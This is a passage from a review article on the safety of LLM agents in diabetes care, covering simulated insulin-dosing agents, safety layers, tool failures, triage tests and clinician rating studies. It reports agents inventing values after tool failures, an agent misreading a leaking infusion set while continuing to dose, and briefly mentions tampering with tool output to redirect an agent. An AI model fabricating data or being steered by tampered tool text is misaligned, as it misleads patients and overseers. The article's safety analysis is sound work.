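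A 39-year-old woman who skipped meals and exercised for hours also did better with the agent. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6% of the time, compared with 6.1% without it. When her glucose kept falling although little insulin was active, the agent identified unreported exercise as a possible cause and chose measures it could reverse.

The third patient is a teenage girl whose infusion set leaks on and off and whose sensor sometimes drifts upward. During the first leak, only 15% of her insulin was getting through. After almost 13 hours, the agent replaced the set and delivery recovered. The leak returned on the second and third days, but the agent attributed its effects to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept dosing. It requested 60 boluses over the three days. The pump delivered 59 and rejected one for coming too soon. The girl spent 11% of the time in range, compared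 with 45% under OpenAPS.

The patient's glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, so the agent scored 100 on the low-glucose component of COGI, which contributed 35 of the agent's 47 points. A pump that delivered no insulin would result in the same 35 points. Going without insulin for long enough can cause fatal ketoacidosis, which COGI does not take into account.

### LLM-T1D: a small model behind a safety layer

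DiabAgent relies on large commercial models. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes LLM-T1D, which uses two much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, and puts fixed code between them and the insulin pump.

The dosing skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. The reward falls as glucose moves away from a safe level, with a penalty of 15,000 for letting it drop to 39 mg/dL. The trained program then doses many virtual patients, and other software turns each situation into text, with fields such as current glucose, trend and insulin on board. Sarkar fine-tuned the language models to produce the same dose from that text, a method called distillation because one model learns to copy another.

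The language model also explains each dose. Its teacher produced only numbers, so the explanation is a plausible reason for the dose, not a record of why the teacher chose it. Human reviewers judged more than 90% of explanations in 100 scenarios to be consistent with the data. Sarkar rightly doesn't treat a good explanation as evidence that the dose is safe.

Instead, every proposed dose passes through a safety layer:

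- If the dose would take insulin on board above the patient's cap, the code cuts it to fit.
- If glucose is near the low range and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, the code blocks everything except basal insulin.
- If the dose contradicts the model's own text, such as a large bolus next to "glucose is falling rapidly", the system discards it, returns to a preset basal rate and alerts a person.

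Sarkar compares LLM-T1D with simulated standard treatment, in which the patient announces meals and makes realistic errors in counting carbohydrate. LLM-T1D received no meal announcements. The tests used 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents eating 180 g of carbohydrate a day. An extreme event is glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, both life-threatening. The table also includes the reinforcement-learning controller from *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024), whose method Sarkar's teacher model follows.

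| Patients | Controller | Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | Days with an extreme event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Standard treatment, meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Adults | G2P2C, no language model | 72.7% | 1.62% |
| Adults | LLM-T1D (LLaMA) | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents | Standard treatment, meals announced | 70.2% | 0% |
| Adolescents | G2P2C, no language model | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| Adolescents | LLM-T1D (LLaMA) | 64.3% | 1.48% |

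In adults, LLM-T1D had better time in range than standard treatment but more than four times as many extreme events. Its rate was 1.60%, or one day in 62 (about six days a year), compared with one day in 286 for standard treatment. Sarkar calls the 73.5% time in range "a monumental achievement", but I don't think any patient would accept that many more extreme events for an extra 3.7 points in range. In adolescents, LLM-T1D did worse on both measures.

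In the adolescent group, all seven numbers that Sarkar gives for the LLaMA model, including the standard deviations, are identical to those Hettiarachchi and colleagues published for G2P2C two years earlier. Two different controllers would not match like that by chance. In the adult group, the two risk indices that Sarkar lists as means, 1.04 and 7.42, are G2P2C's medians. A note under the table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites the G2P2C paper. It is unclear how many of Sarkar's numbers came from running a language model.

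The warning about averages still applies, because it holds for G2P2C's results. A controller can raise time in range while making rare disasters more common. COGI wouldn't show this either, because a single drop to 35 mg/dL may last only a few minutes of the day.

Sarkar's paper also doesn't show what the safety layer achieved. It lists the layer's intervention rate among its analyses, but reports neither that rate nor a run with the layer switched off.

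### What dose limits prevent, and what they miss

The simplest limit is a maximum bolus, which blocks a single excessive dose, such as 50 units instead of 5.0, but not repeated smaller doses. Suppose the maximum is 3 units and each unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL. Four maximum boluses in an hour total 12 units, enough to lower glucose by 540 mg/dL if no food offsets them. The OpenAPS document warns that pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often one can be given, so software that repeated a command by mistake could deliver a lethal amount.

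The first version of OpenAPS avoided the danger by never giving boluses. It only set temporary basal rates, and repeating that command makes the same rate last slightly longer. It also kept the rate low enough that the patient could always make up for a malfunction by eating. The later version gives small boluses, but first checks the pump's history and the insulin left in its reservoir to make sure that every recent dose has been counted. Each bolus is at most a third of the insulin that the program estimates is needed.

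A cap on insulin on board directly limits repeated boluses. With a cap of 5 units, the code allows the first 3-unit bolus, cuts the second to 2 units, and blocks the rest until some insulin has worn off. The phone app described in AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* limits each automatic bolus to the smallest of three amounts, one of which is the amount left under the cap.

But the cap counts only insulin in the log. If someone injects insulin by pen and doesn't record it, the software will add a full dose on top. The teenage girl's leaking infusion set caused the opposite error. The log showed that the pump had delivered 59 boluses, but much of that insulin never reached her, and she needed a new infusion set. A strict cap would have counted the lost insulin as active and blocked further doses, leaving her with even less.

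False sensor readings also get past limits. The nine-year-old's sensor showed 94 mg/dL when her blood glucose was 50. Under the example rule in LLM-T1D, a reading of 94 blocks a bolus only if readings are also falling fast, and a drifting sensor can hide the fall. Checking the dose against the explanation won't help, since both would use the same wrong number. The cap limits the harm, but 5 units at 45 mg/dL per unit can still lower glucose by 225 mg/dL. The useful safeguard in her case was a second measurement, which fixed code could require before any large correction.

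Limits also act only on doses that the model proposes, so they can't protect against a missing one. That requires a safe default, such as OpenAPS's return to the patient's programmed basal rate when information is missing or contradictory. The system also needs an alarm for glucose that stays high despite repeated doses. Such an alarm might have detected the second leak in DiabAgent within hours.

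### Controllers and unfamiliar patients

A fixed rule can even make control worse. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied eight methods for training controllers to stay within safety limits. None uses a language model, but they resemble the teacher in LLM-T1D. Kwon and colleagues trained each controller on one simulated patient per age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on nine others.

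Seven of the eight controllers kept glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time in the patient they had trained on. In unfamiliar patients, their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and all seven missed the 80% they had been trained to reach, so learning to control one patient's glucose safely didn't make them safe for others. The eighth controller stayed under 40% in every patient.

The researchers then added two kinds of safety layer, or shield, to the finished controllers. The first used fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin on board, and it often left patients worse off than no shield. It corrected high glucose so forcefully that glucose fell too low, then called for food, which raised glucose again. Because this shield could add insulin as well as block it, the result isn't evidence against simple caps, which can only limit insulin. It does show that a rule that seems sensible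 needs testing together with the controller it is meant to protect.

The second shield forecasts glucose for up to two hours under each candidate dose and steers the controller away from any dose predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL. In type 1 diabetes, this raised time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight controllers and made almost no difference to the other two. Unlike a threshold on current glucose, the forecast can anticipate the effect of stacked doses.

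Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the shield. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the forecast never exceeds true glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. Then any dose that passes the 80 mg/dL test has at least a 99% chance of keeping glucose above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period. The proof is sound, but the guarantee depends on the assumption about the forecast. Even if that assumption holds, the chance of at least one failure over 24 decisions in a day could be as high as 24%. The shield they built also only makes a risky dose less likely to be chosen, without forbidding it.

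The forecasts were off by less than 3 mg/dL on average, but the same simulator had generated the training data. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the forecasts fail. Unannounced exercise worries me more, because the forecast would be too high and the shield would let through a dose it should stop.

An agent like DiabAgent may handle unfamiliar patients better, since it isn't designed around a particular patient and takes notes as it goes. It still has to guess on its first day with a new patient, and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same patients.

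### What simulated patients can establish

Some of these experiments would be unethical with people, such as giving a nine-year-old a faulty sensor and withholding her breakfast to see what the software does. Researchers can run them in a simulator, then replay the same three days with a different controller. Simulation also saves time. G2P2C began its planning phase after roughly 200,000 practice steps of five minutes each, which would take almost two years with a real patient.

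In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration agreed that the UVA/Padova simulator could replace animal tests of insulin controllers before human trials. LLM-T1D and G2P2C use versions of it. DiabetSim uses a different physiological model, and Li and colleagues state that the gap between that model and real physiology limits how far their results apply to patients.

A bad result in simulation is therefore more informative than a good one. An agent that overlooks a recurring leak in DiabetSim would very probably overlook one in real use, but an agent that passes has dealt only with the problems the simulator's developers thought to include. Simulated patients don't mistype a dose, ignore an alarm or lend their phone to a sibling. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of software that recommends actions to people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that virtual subjects don't capture the full variability of how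 real patients behave.

Even with a perfect simulator, a short test can miss rare events. SweetBench covers 212 × 3 = 636 patient-days per controller. If an agent made a life-threatening mistake once in 1,000 patient-days on average, a test of that length would miss it slightly more often than not. Among 10,000 users, the same mistake would happen about ten times a day.

Sarkar proposes testing the software next on recorded data from real sensors and pumps, then in a "shadow mode" in which it recommends doses without giving them, and only then in supervised trials. The order is sensible, but if the software would have given 4 units where the patient took 2, the first two steps can't show how the patient's glucose would have responded to the larger dose.

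## How does an error in one step become harmful advice?

The agents in those simulations controlled a pump. Most patient-facing agents only give advice, so a mistake must reach the reply before anyone can act on it. The mistake can start in the patient's message, in one of the tools or in the reply itself, and later steps can pass it on even when they work correctly. The mealtime dose worked out in the first section is an example.

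### A dose with 1.5 units missing

The patient in that example needed 6 units for a 60 g meal and 2 to correct high glucose, minus the 1.5 still active from an earlier bolus, for a total of 6.5. If the record of that bolus never reaches the calculator, it returns 8 units, which is correct for the inputs it received but 1.5 units more than the patient needs.

If the patient takes 8 units, they will have 9.5 units of active insulin in total. Six of those cover the meal. The other 3.5 lower glucose by 3.5 × 45 = 157.5 mg/dL, from 200 to about 42, which is dangerously low and far below the target of 110. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the formula leaves out exercise and the body's defences against low glucose.

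A maximum-dose limit probably wouldn't catch this 8-unit dose. The same patient needs 10 units for a meal with 100 g of carbohydrate, so a limit low enough to block 8 units would also block doses they need. A cap on insulin on board, like the one in Sarkar's safety layer, counts only logged insulin. A 9-unit cap would allow the dose because the code would count 8 units instead of 9.5.

Checks on the inputs work better, though each one catches only some versions of the error:

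| How the 1.5 units went missing | Required field | Check on age of data | Asking the patient | 10-unit maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log returned no value | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Software turned the missing value into zero | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The log last updated before the earlier bolus | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
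| The patient used an insulin pen and didn't log it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if they remember | Misses it |

If insulin on board is a required field, the calculator won't run without a value for it. This check works only if the software distinguishes "unknown" from "zero", and an LLM that fills in the tool call could still defeat it by entering 0 when the value is unknown. Street (2026) warns in *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, published by a British diabetes technology network, that LLMs may fill in missing information to keep a conversation going.

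The age check depends on how long insulin stays active. *AIDCare* uses an upper limit of four hours, so the log has to cover the last four hours without a gap. The question to the patient can be short: "Have you taken any fast-acting insulin in the past four hours, by pump or pen?"

### Do language models ask about earlier insulin?

*Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs mention insulin still active from earlier doses without being asked. The researchers wrote 120 questions from imaginary caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes. Each question described the child, gave a glucose reading between 250 and 400 mg/dL and asked what to do immediately. The researchers counted an answer as a potential safety failure if it recommended an immediate correction dose without clearly warning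 the caregiver to account for active insulin.

Failure rates ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, which the team tested on 50 of the questions. Claude's chat interface failed on 58% of the same 50.

Failure rates fell when the caregiver gave more detail. If the question mentioned that the child was on a basal-bolus regimen, which generally lacks a pump's built-in tracking of active insulin, the four models tested through programming interfaces each failed at most 38.3% of the time. If it mentioned a recent bolus or meal, failures almost disappeared. The models could evidently apply the relevant information but often didn't until the caregiver supplied the missing fact, and caregivers who think to mention the last bolus are the ones who least need the warning.

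GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and its grades closely matched a human reviewer's. The rates measure missing warnings, not injuries. The omission would not harm a child with no active insulin, and some families would remember their care plan's rule on how often to give a correction dose. Healey and colleagues recommend that patient-facing systems verify recent insulin doses before advising on a correction dose. A developer could enforce this by making recent insulin a required field.

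LLMs can also suggest a high dose when they have the usual clinical facts. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, entered the records of 60 patients with gestational diabetes (diabetes that begins in pregnancy) into ChatGPT and compared its insulin doses with those the patients' clinicians had prescribed. ChatGPT's starting dose was 13.3 units a day higher on average. Two to three weeks later, the clinicians had raised their doses by 10.9 units, which brought them close to ChatGPT's starting dose.

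ChatGPT's doses might bring glucose under control sooner, as Murphy and colleagues suggest, but a lower starting dose gives a clinician time to see how a patient responds. No patient took ChatGPT's doses, so the comparison can't show how many would have had low glucose in the first two weeks.

### Units, times and facts the patient leaves out

Some mistakes begin with an ambiguous message. In *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*, Hussain and Grundy (2025) asked three models, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" All three answered without confirming the unit. GPT-4 assumed mg/dL, the American unit, and treated the reading as life-threateningly low. GPT-4o and its smaller version assumed mmol/L, the unit used in Australia and Britain, and treated it as dangerously high, since 25 mmol/L is about 450 mg/dL.

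A glucose reading of 25 with no unit can call for opposite treatments. Sugar can save someone at 25 mg/dL, but it makes matters worse for someone at 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL). These models are now old, but the ambiguity remains, and a simple range check can't remove it. A reading of 110 is almost certainly in mg/dL and a reading of 6 in mmol/L, but 25 is possible in either unit and an emergency in both. The agent has to get the unit from the meter or ask the user.

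Times can also be ambiguous. A patient who writes at 8 pm that they "took 4 units at 7" may mean one hour ago or 13 hours ago. Most of the insulin is still active in the first case, and practically none is in the second. If the agent puts the wrong time in a tool call, the call still looks complete.

The most dangerous omission may be a fact the patient considers irrelevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper on how developers should test medical chatbots, describes an adult who has been vomiting since the previous night and thinks it will pass with sleep. They take "shots" for diabetes but have skipped them because they aren't eating. In type 1 diabetes, skipping insulin can lead to ketoacidosis even in someone who isn't eating, and ketoacidosis causes vomiting.

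*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) says a safe system should ask early about the type of diabetes, missed insulin, glucose, ketones (the acids that build up in ketoacidosis), breathing, abdominal pain and confusion. If the answers reveal missed insulin and abnormal breathing, the system should advise urgent care. This list is a proposed standard and doesn't show how often current systems meet it. But an agent that answered only a patient's question about an upset stomach could give accurate advice on sipping fluids and still delay treatment for ketoacidosis.

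### Tools that fail without an error message

The agent may also use the wrong tool, as CGM-Agent risked doing when it accepted questions that glucose readings can't answer. Even the right tool can return an ambiguous result. If an agent requests recent boluses from a pump's server and receives an empty list, that could mean that the patient took no boluses, or that the server lost its connection to the pump. If the connection was lost but the LLM assumes there were no boluses, the LLM itself causes the error of the missing 1.5 units.

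*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents on 1,024 items set in 16 fictional company systems, none of them medical. In each item, the agent made a correct request and the tool returned nothing usable. Agents often stated a value that the tool had never returned. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marked the request as failed, and the subject of the question made little difference.

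Adding one sentence to the prompt cut these false answers roughly tenfold by telling the model what it could do instead of answering. The developer of a diabetes agent could apply the same idea by giving the agent an "insulin history unavailable" result and having ordinary code stop the dose calculation whenever that result appears.

Tools can also return damaged or incomplete data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with deliberately introduced faults, such as cut-off query results and locked databases. Agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 19 to 68% of the faulty runs, and confidently gave an invented answer in 6 to 26%. Most of the invented answers came from agents accepting bad data the first time it appeared. Instructing an agent to retry after an error therefore won't help much, because it hasn't noticed the error.

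Old data causes a milder version of the same problem. If a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL is 20 minutes old and glucose has been falling by 3 mg/dL per minute since then, it is now 140. The correction for our patient should be (140 − 110) ÷ 45 = 0.7 units, but the calculator, using the old reading, returns 2. Every reading needs a timestamp, and the code should reject any reading that is too old for the decision.

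Someone may also try to change an agent's behaviour by tampering with the text a tool returns, so developers should limit what any tool result can make the agent do.

### "What if I take two more units?"

An agent might answer this question by calling a forecaster, a program that predicts glucose from past readings and insulin doses. Developers usually judge forecasters by their average error. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) shows that a forecaster can have a low average error and still be a poor guide to insulin doses.

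They first tested warnings of low glucose on records from four clinical trials. They set each forecaster's alarm with a target of two false alarms per patient per day and counted a warning only if it came at least 15 minutes before the low began. For most lows, the forecasters caught 67.6% on average, but they caught only 49.5% of those that began within half an hour after a bolus. In the trial with children aged two to five, the best forecaster caught 27.3% of lows after a bolus.

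Real records show only what happened, so the researchers then used a simulator to test "what if" questions. They ran the same virtual patient with the same history and meals but different insulin, and compared the simulated change in glucose after four hours with the predicted change.

When background insulin was changed, six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction for glucose more than 90% of the time, as if more insulin raised it. The seventh, DLinear, predicted no change. The six did better with an extra bolus, which is what the patient is asking about, getting the direction right in 48 to 86% of cases. DLinear again predicted no change.

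The training data probably explains this. The forecasters learned from simulated patients whose pump software gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising. In those records, background insulin had a correlation of +0.45 with later glucose. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, the correlation was −0.93. A forecaster can predict glucose quite well on ordinary days from the first correlation, but it needs the second to compare doses.

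DLinear is the clearest case of a forecaster that scores well even though its design prevents insulin from influencing its glucose forecast. In the trial with participants aged 14 to 71, its typical error an hour ahead was 23.1 mg/dL, barely worse than the best forecaster's 22.0, and it caught more lows than any other forecaster. For our patient, two more units of insulin should lower glucose by about 90 mg/dL, but DLinear would forecast the same curve with or without them.

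Forecasts that usually get the direction of a bolus's effect right can still lead to poor choices. The ARIMAX model predicted the direction correctly in 85.7% of cases. But when Namazi and Shakeri used its forecasts to pick the best of 14 options, the picks matched the simulator's best option 6.25% of the time, no better than picking at random. Picks based on the best forecasting model matched it 31.25% of the time. The scoring stops after four hours, so it may favour large doses that cause low blood glucose later.

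None of these forecasters is an LLM, and the tests didn't include forecasters built on equations for how the body handles insulin, which may do better. Before connecting a forecaster to an agent, a developer can at least check that raising the insulin input, with everything else unchanged, lowers predicted glucose by a believable amount.

### From a correct result to a wrong reply

After the tools have run, the LLM writes the answer and can change a number in the process. The openCHA diet agent's wrong protein percentage may have arisen at this stage. Ordinary code can catch such a change by comparing each figure in the reply with the tool's output.

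Missing advice is harder to detect than false advice because every sentence in the reply may be true. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a physician reviewing chatbot answers about type 2 diabetes found that Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, explained low glucose without mentioning when to eat sugar or call for help. *Natural Language AI Models and Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on high glucose in children left out testing for ketones at home. Prewritten instructions avoid this problem in the few situations where the advice must be complete.

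Retrieval can omit important advice before the LLM starts writing. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026) divides its documents into chunks of about 500 characters and fetches the two that best match the current question, roughly 150 to 200 words in total. If a chunk gives a general rule and the exception for pregnancy comes two paragraphs later, the LLM may never receive the exception. The search also uses only the latest question, so if a patient asks about insulin and then "And when I'm ill?", the second search does not include insulin.

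Outdated passages are a further risk. An old edition of the American Diabetes Association's standards, for example, would still list requirements for starting automated insulin delivery that the association has since dropped. Old and new editions use similar wording, so a search based on similarity may return either. Developers can remove old editions and store a date with each passage. Kishore and Navaneethan do not report how often outdated guidance reaches patients.

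### What happens when five reliable steps are combined

Suppose an answer depends on five steps: understanding the message, choosing the tool, fetching the data, calculating and writing the reply. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). About one answer in ten then contains an error, even though each step is wrong only 2% of the time.

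Errors in different steps aren't independent. A vague message makes the agent more likely to choose both the wrong tool and the wrong dates, so errors cluster in the same conversations. As a result, more answers can be right than the simple calculation suggests. If all five steps always failed together, 98% of answers would be right. But the failures would then affect the same kinds of patient in the same kinds of situation, such as someone who is ill, eating little and typing in a hurry.

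Shared causes of error are most harmful when they affect both a calculation and its safety check. Suppose 2% of dose calculations are wrong because the insulin record is incomplete, and a second check misses one wrong dose in ten. If the check uses a separate source of information, 0.2% of calculations lead to an undetected error. If it uses the same incomplete record, it may miss every wrong dose, and the figure stays at 2%. Asking the patient is valuable partly because it provides information that doesn't depend on the record.

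### Missed emergencies

The most widely reported test of urgent advice covers ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and asked it to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

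That 52% failure rate is a poor guide to performance on diabetes, because 28 of the 33 failures came from a single asthma scenario. The other five were among the 32 answers about a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis. The failure rate for ketoacidosis was therefore 16%, which is still worrying because the condition can be fatal.

According to the published counts, all five of those answers were among the 16 in which ChatGPT Health had the man's laboratory results. When it had only his symptoms, it told him to go to the emergency department every time. Its explanations show how accurate data could mislead it. In one, it said that his potassium and creatinine were fine for now, "which is reassuring", though the same results showed ketoacidosis. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent does not always become safer when a tool gives it more information.

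Making a model's answers more consistent doesn't necessarily make them safer. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on symptoms described in Japanese. With settings that made its answers more repeatable, the model still failed to recommend urgent action in cases with clear warning signs.

### Same patient, different answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues also added remarks from family or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the level of urgency changed in 13.3% of answers with these remarks, compared with 3.3% without them. Most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable, and the effect wasn't significant in clear cases. This matters in diabetes because relatives often describe the symptoms of low blood sugar for someone too confused to type.

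A patient's tone can have a similar effect. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with five older LLMs on general medical cases. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians at first (91.7% against 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Most of the LLMs also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, so not all their mistakes risked missing an emergency.

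Chatbots can answer the same question differently at different times. Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how people should adjust their diabetes medicines while fasting from dawn to sunset. They put 23 questions to each chatbot in English and Arabic, then repeated them two weeks later. Of the 276 answers, 30 contradicted the guideline or contained harmful advice. For about a third of the questions, the accuracy rating was different the second time.

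In the same study, 91% of answers received the top mark for safety and only about 25 received a lower one. At least a few of the 30 harmful or contradictory answers must therefore have received the top mark. Answers scored higher on safety for including warnings and advice to see a clinician, but an answer can include both and still give a wrong dose.

Harmful or contradictory answers made up 13.8% of the Arabic answers and 8.0% of the English ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the share of fully correct answers was almost the same in the two languages. A larger test could show whether Arabic speakers face a higher risk.

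The data on race are equally limited. When laboratory results were included, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of ketoacidosis in four of eight answers about a Black patient and one of eight about a white patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the whole study, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference by race or sex, but their results were also compatible with urgency being underestimated up to 14 percentage points more often for Black patients.

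### Why people may not catch the mistake

A wrong answer can harm a patient only if the patient accepts it. Wrong answers are hard for patients to recognize because an LLM recommends a dose as fluently when data are missing as when the record is complete. Healey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted AI-generated medical advice even when it was inaccurate.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use an LLM or other sources to judge ten medical scenarios. They concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement. The LLMs tested, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, but better models won't remove the whole problem because some users leave out symptoms or misapply correct advice.

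Clinicians can also accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. This tendency, called automation bias, can get worse after a long run of good suggestions. In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (2026), five endocrinologists reviewed 300 treatment recommendations from small LLMs trained on health records. Of these, 32 (about one in nine) were judged potentially risky by at least one endocrinologist. A doctor at the end of a busy clinic may approve the same recommendations without looking for faults as the study's reviewers did.

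Kishore and Navaneethan list remedies such as recording how often clinicians override the software and adding a deliberate pause before they accept a suggestion. They found no examples of these measures being used in diabetes care. A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that clinicians aren't checking its suggestions. A hospital could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a known error during training.

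### Has anyone been hurt?

The studies described here measured wrong or incomplete answers, mostly to invented patients. No one took the dose in the worked example, and the resulting glucose of 42 mg/dL is a calculation. PubMed, the main index of medical research, appears to contain no case report of a patient injured by an LLM's diabetes advice.

A lack of cases in medical journals is weak evidence of safety. News reports, complaints and company records could contain cases that were never published there. Low glucose is also common in people who take insulin, so a low caused by bad advice looks like any other. An emergency department would record the patient's glucose and perhaps the last insulin dose, but staff may have no reason to ask how the patient decided on that dose.

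## What has been tested with clinicians and patients?

Most of the evidence so far consists of experts' opinions of written answers, and the few studies with patients have been small. Nobody appears to have completed a randomised trial of an LLM system in diabetes. Such a trial can find harm that an emergency department would miss, because researchers count episodes of low glucose in everyone who uses the agent and compare the count with that of similar people who don't.

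### Six specialists rate an assistant and each other

The most detailed rating study is *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, by London researchers and clinicians. Their assistant uses GPT-5.1 to answer patients' questions about CGM records. Ordinary code calculates time in range and the other standard figures, which GPT-5.1 then receives along with two glucose charts, a description of the patient and two retrieved passages. The team instructed it to explain patterns and to avoid recommending doses or changes in treatment.

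The team built 12 cases from real sensor recordings, nine of type 1 diabetes and three of type 2, and wrote a partly fictional history for each. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians each took two cases and answered 12 questions per case, as if writing to a patient. The questions covered glucose patterns, food, exercise, medicines, emotional worries, long-term goals and devices. The assistant answered the same 144 questions. The clinicians then rated the unlabelled answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Three clinicians rated each answer, and nobody rated their own.

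| Quality | Assistant | Clinicians | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 1.06 |
| Actionability (clear next steps) | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.99 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.71 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.56 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.50 |
| Average of all six | 4.37 | 3.58 | 0.78 |

The overall difference has a narrow margin of error (0.69 to 0.87), so chance is unlikely to explain it. Bias is harder to rule out because the raters could usually tell who had written each answer. They identified the source correctly in 697 of 864 ratings (81%), and in 87.5% of the ratings where they made a guess. Five of the six raters did better than chance. Most raters gave higher scores to answers they believed came from the assistant. They may have favoured the assistant, or they may have learned that it usually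 wrote the fuller, better-organised answers.

The assistant's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the team had suggested 150 to 250. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the scores, since longer answers did not score higher overall. But the clinicians wrote without a template or retrieved guidance, while the team had designed the assistant's prompt to produce clear and empathetic text. One specialist who gave feedback on that prompt and helped write the questions also rated the answers.

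Accuracy matters most for safety, but raters agreed on it least. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single accuracy rating was 0.09, and averaging three ratings raised it only to 0.22. Most answers scored around 4, which left few differences for raters to agree on. Even so, a half-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence about which answers contained mistakes.

In 432 ratings of the assistant's answers, the raters also flagged 40 minor safety concerns and 3 major ones. The clinicians' answers received 42 minor flags and 3 major ones. The published rate of 0.7% for major concerns is a percentage of ratings, not answers. Three specialists rated each answer, so the assistant's 43 flags fell on between 15 and 43 of its 144 answers, or 10 to 30%. The range for the clinicians' answers is almost the same.

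Similar totals can include different kinds of mistakes. Raters explained only 23 of their flags, and 20 of those explanations were about the assistant. Thirteen were about whether a patient met the National Health Service's weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs, which lower glucose and appetite. Retrieval should help with local rules like these if the right document is in the collection. When the team checked 24 of the assistant's answers, the top retrieved passage directly supported 8, was broadly relevant to 7, and was barely related or unrelated to the other 9. The high ratings may therefore be due more to GPT-5.1 and its prompt than to retrieval.

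### Thirty experts and one patient

In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited far more raters but used a single case. Their system combines conventional medicine with traditional Chinese medicine. One LLM extracts the facts from a patient's record, and a search program selects five passages. A larger LLM then writes recommendations as an endocrinologist, a traditional practitioner and a health manager, and merges them into one plan.

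Thirty senior clinicians rated plans for one patient with complicated type 2 diabetes, without knowing who or what had written them. The plans came from CDTD-Agent, two physicians and three general chatbots (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Doubao). On conventional drug treatment, CDTD-Agent scored 4.07 out of 5, the physicians 4.03 and 3.93, and the chatbots between 1.37 and 1.60. On safety, CDTD-Agent scored 4.33, one physician 4.40 and the other 3.63. CDTD-Agent's lifestyle advice did no better than the chatbots'.

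When the team then ran the larger LLM without retrieval or separate roles, its scores fell to 2.27 for drug treatment and 3.10 for safety. These features evidently helped with this patient, but the team removed them together, so the result can't show which one mattered.

Having 30 raters makes the average opinion of each plan more precise, but it doesn't add any patients. Each system also produced only one plan, and a second attempt might have omitted a drug or missed a contraindication. The scores are equally consistent with CDTD-Agent matching the two physicians in general and with it having done well on a case that suited it.

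The ratings are also hard to interpret. Two clinicians later checked whether the chatbots' plans covered eight areas of conventional treatment. Doubao covered five adequately, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek covered none, yet the 30 experts gave Doubao the lowest score for drug treatment. One serious error may have outweighed what it got right, but this can't be confirmed because the experts gave no reasons for their scores.

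### Why a well-rated answer may not lower glucose

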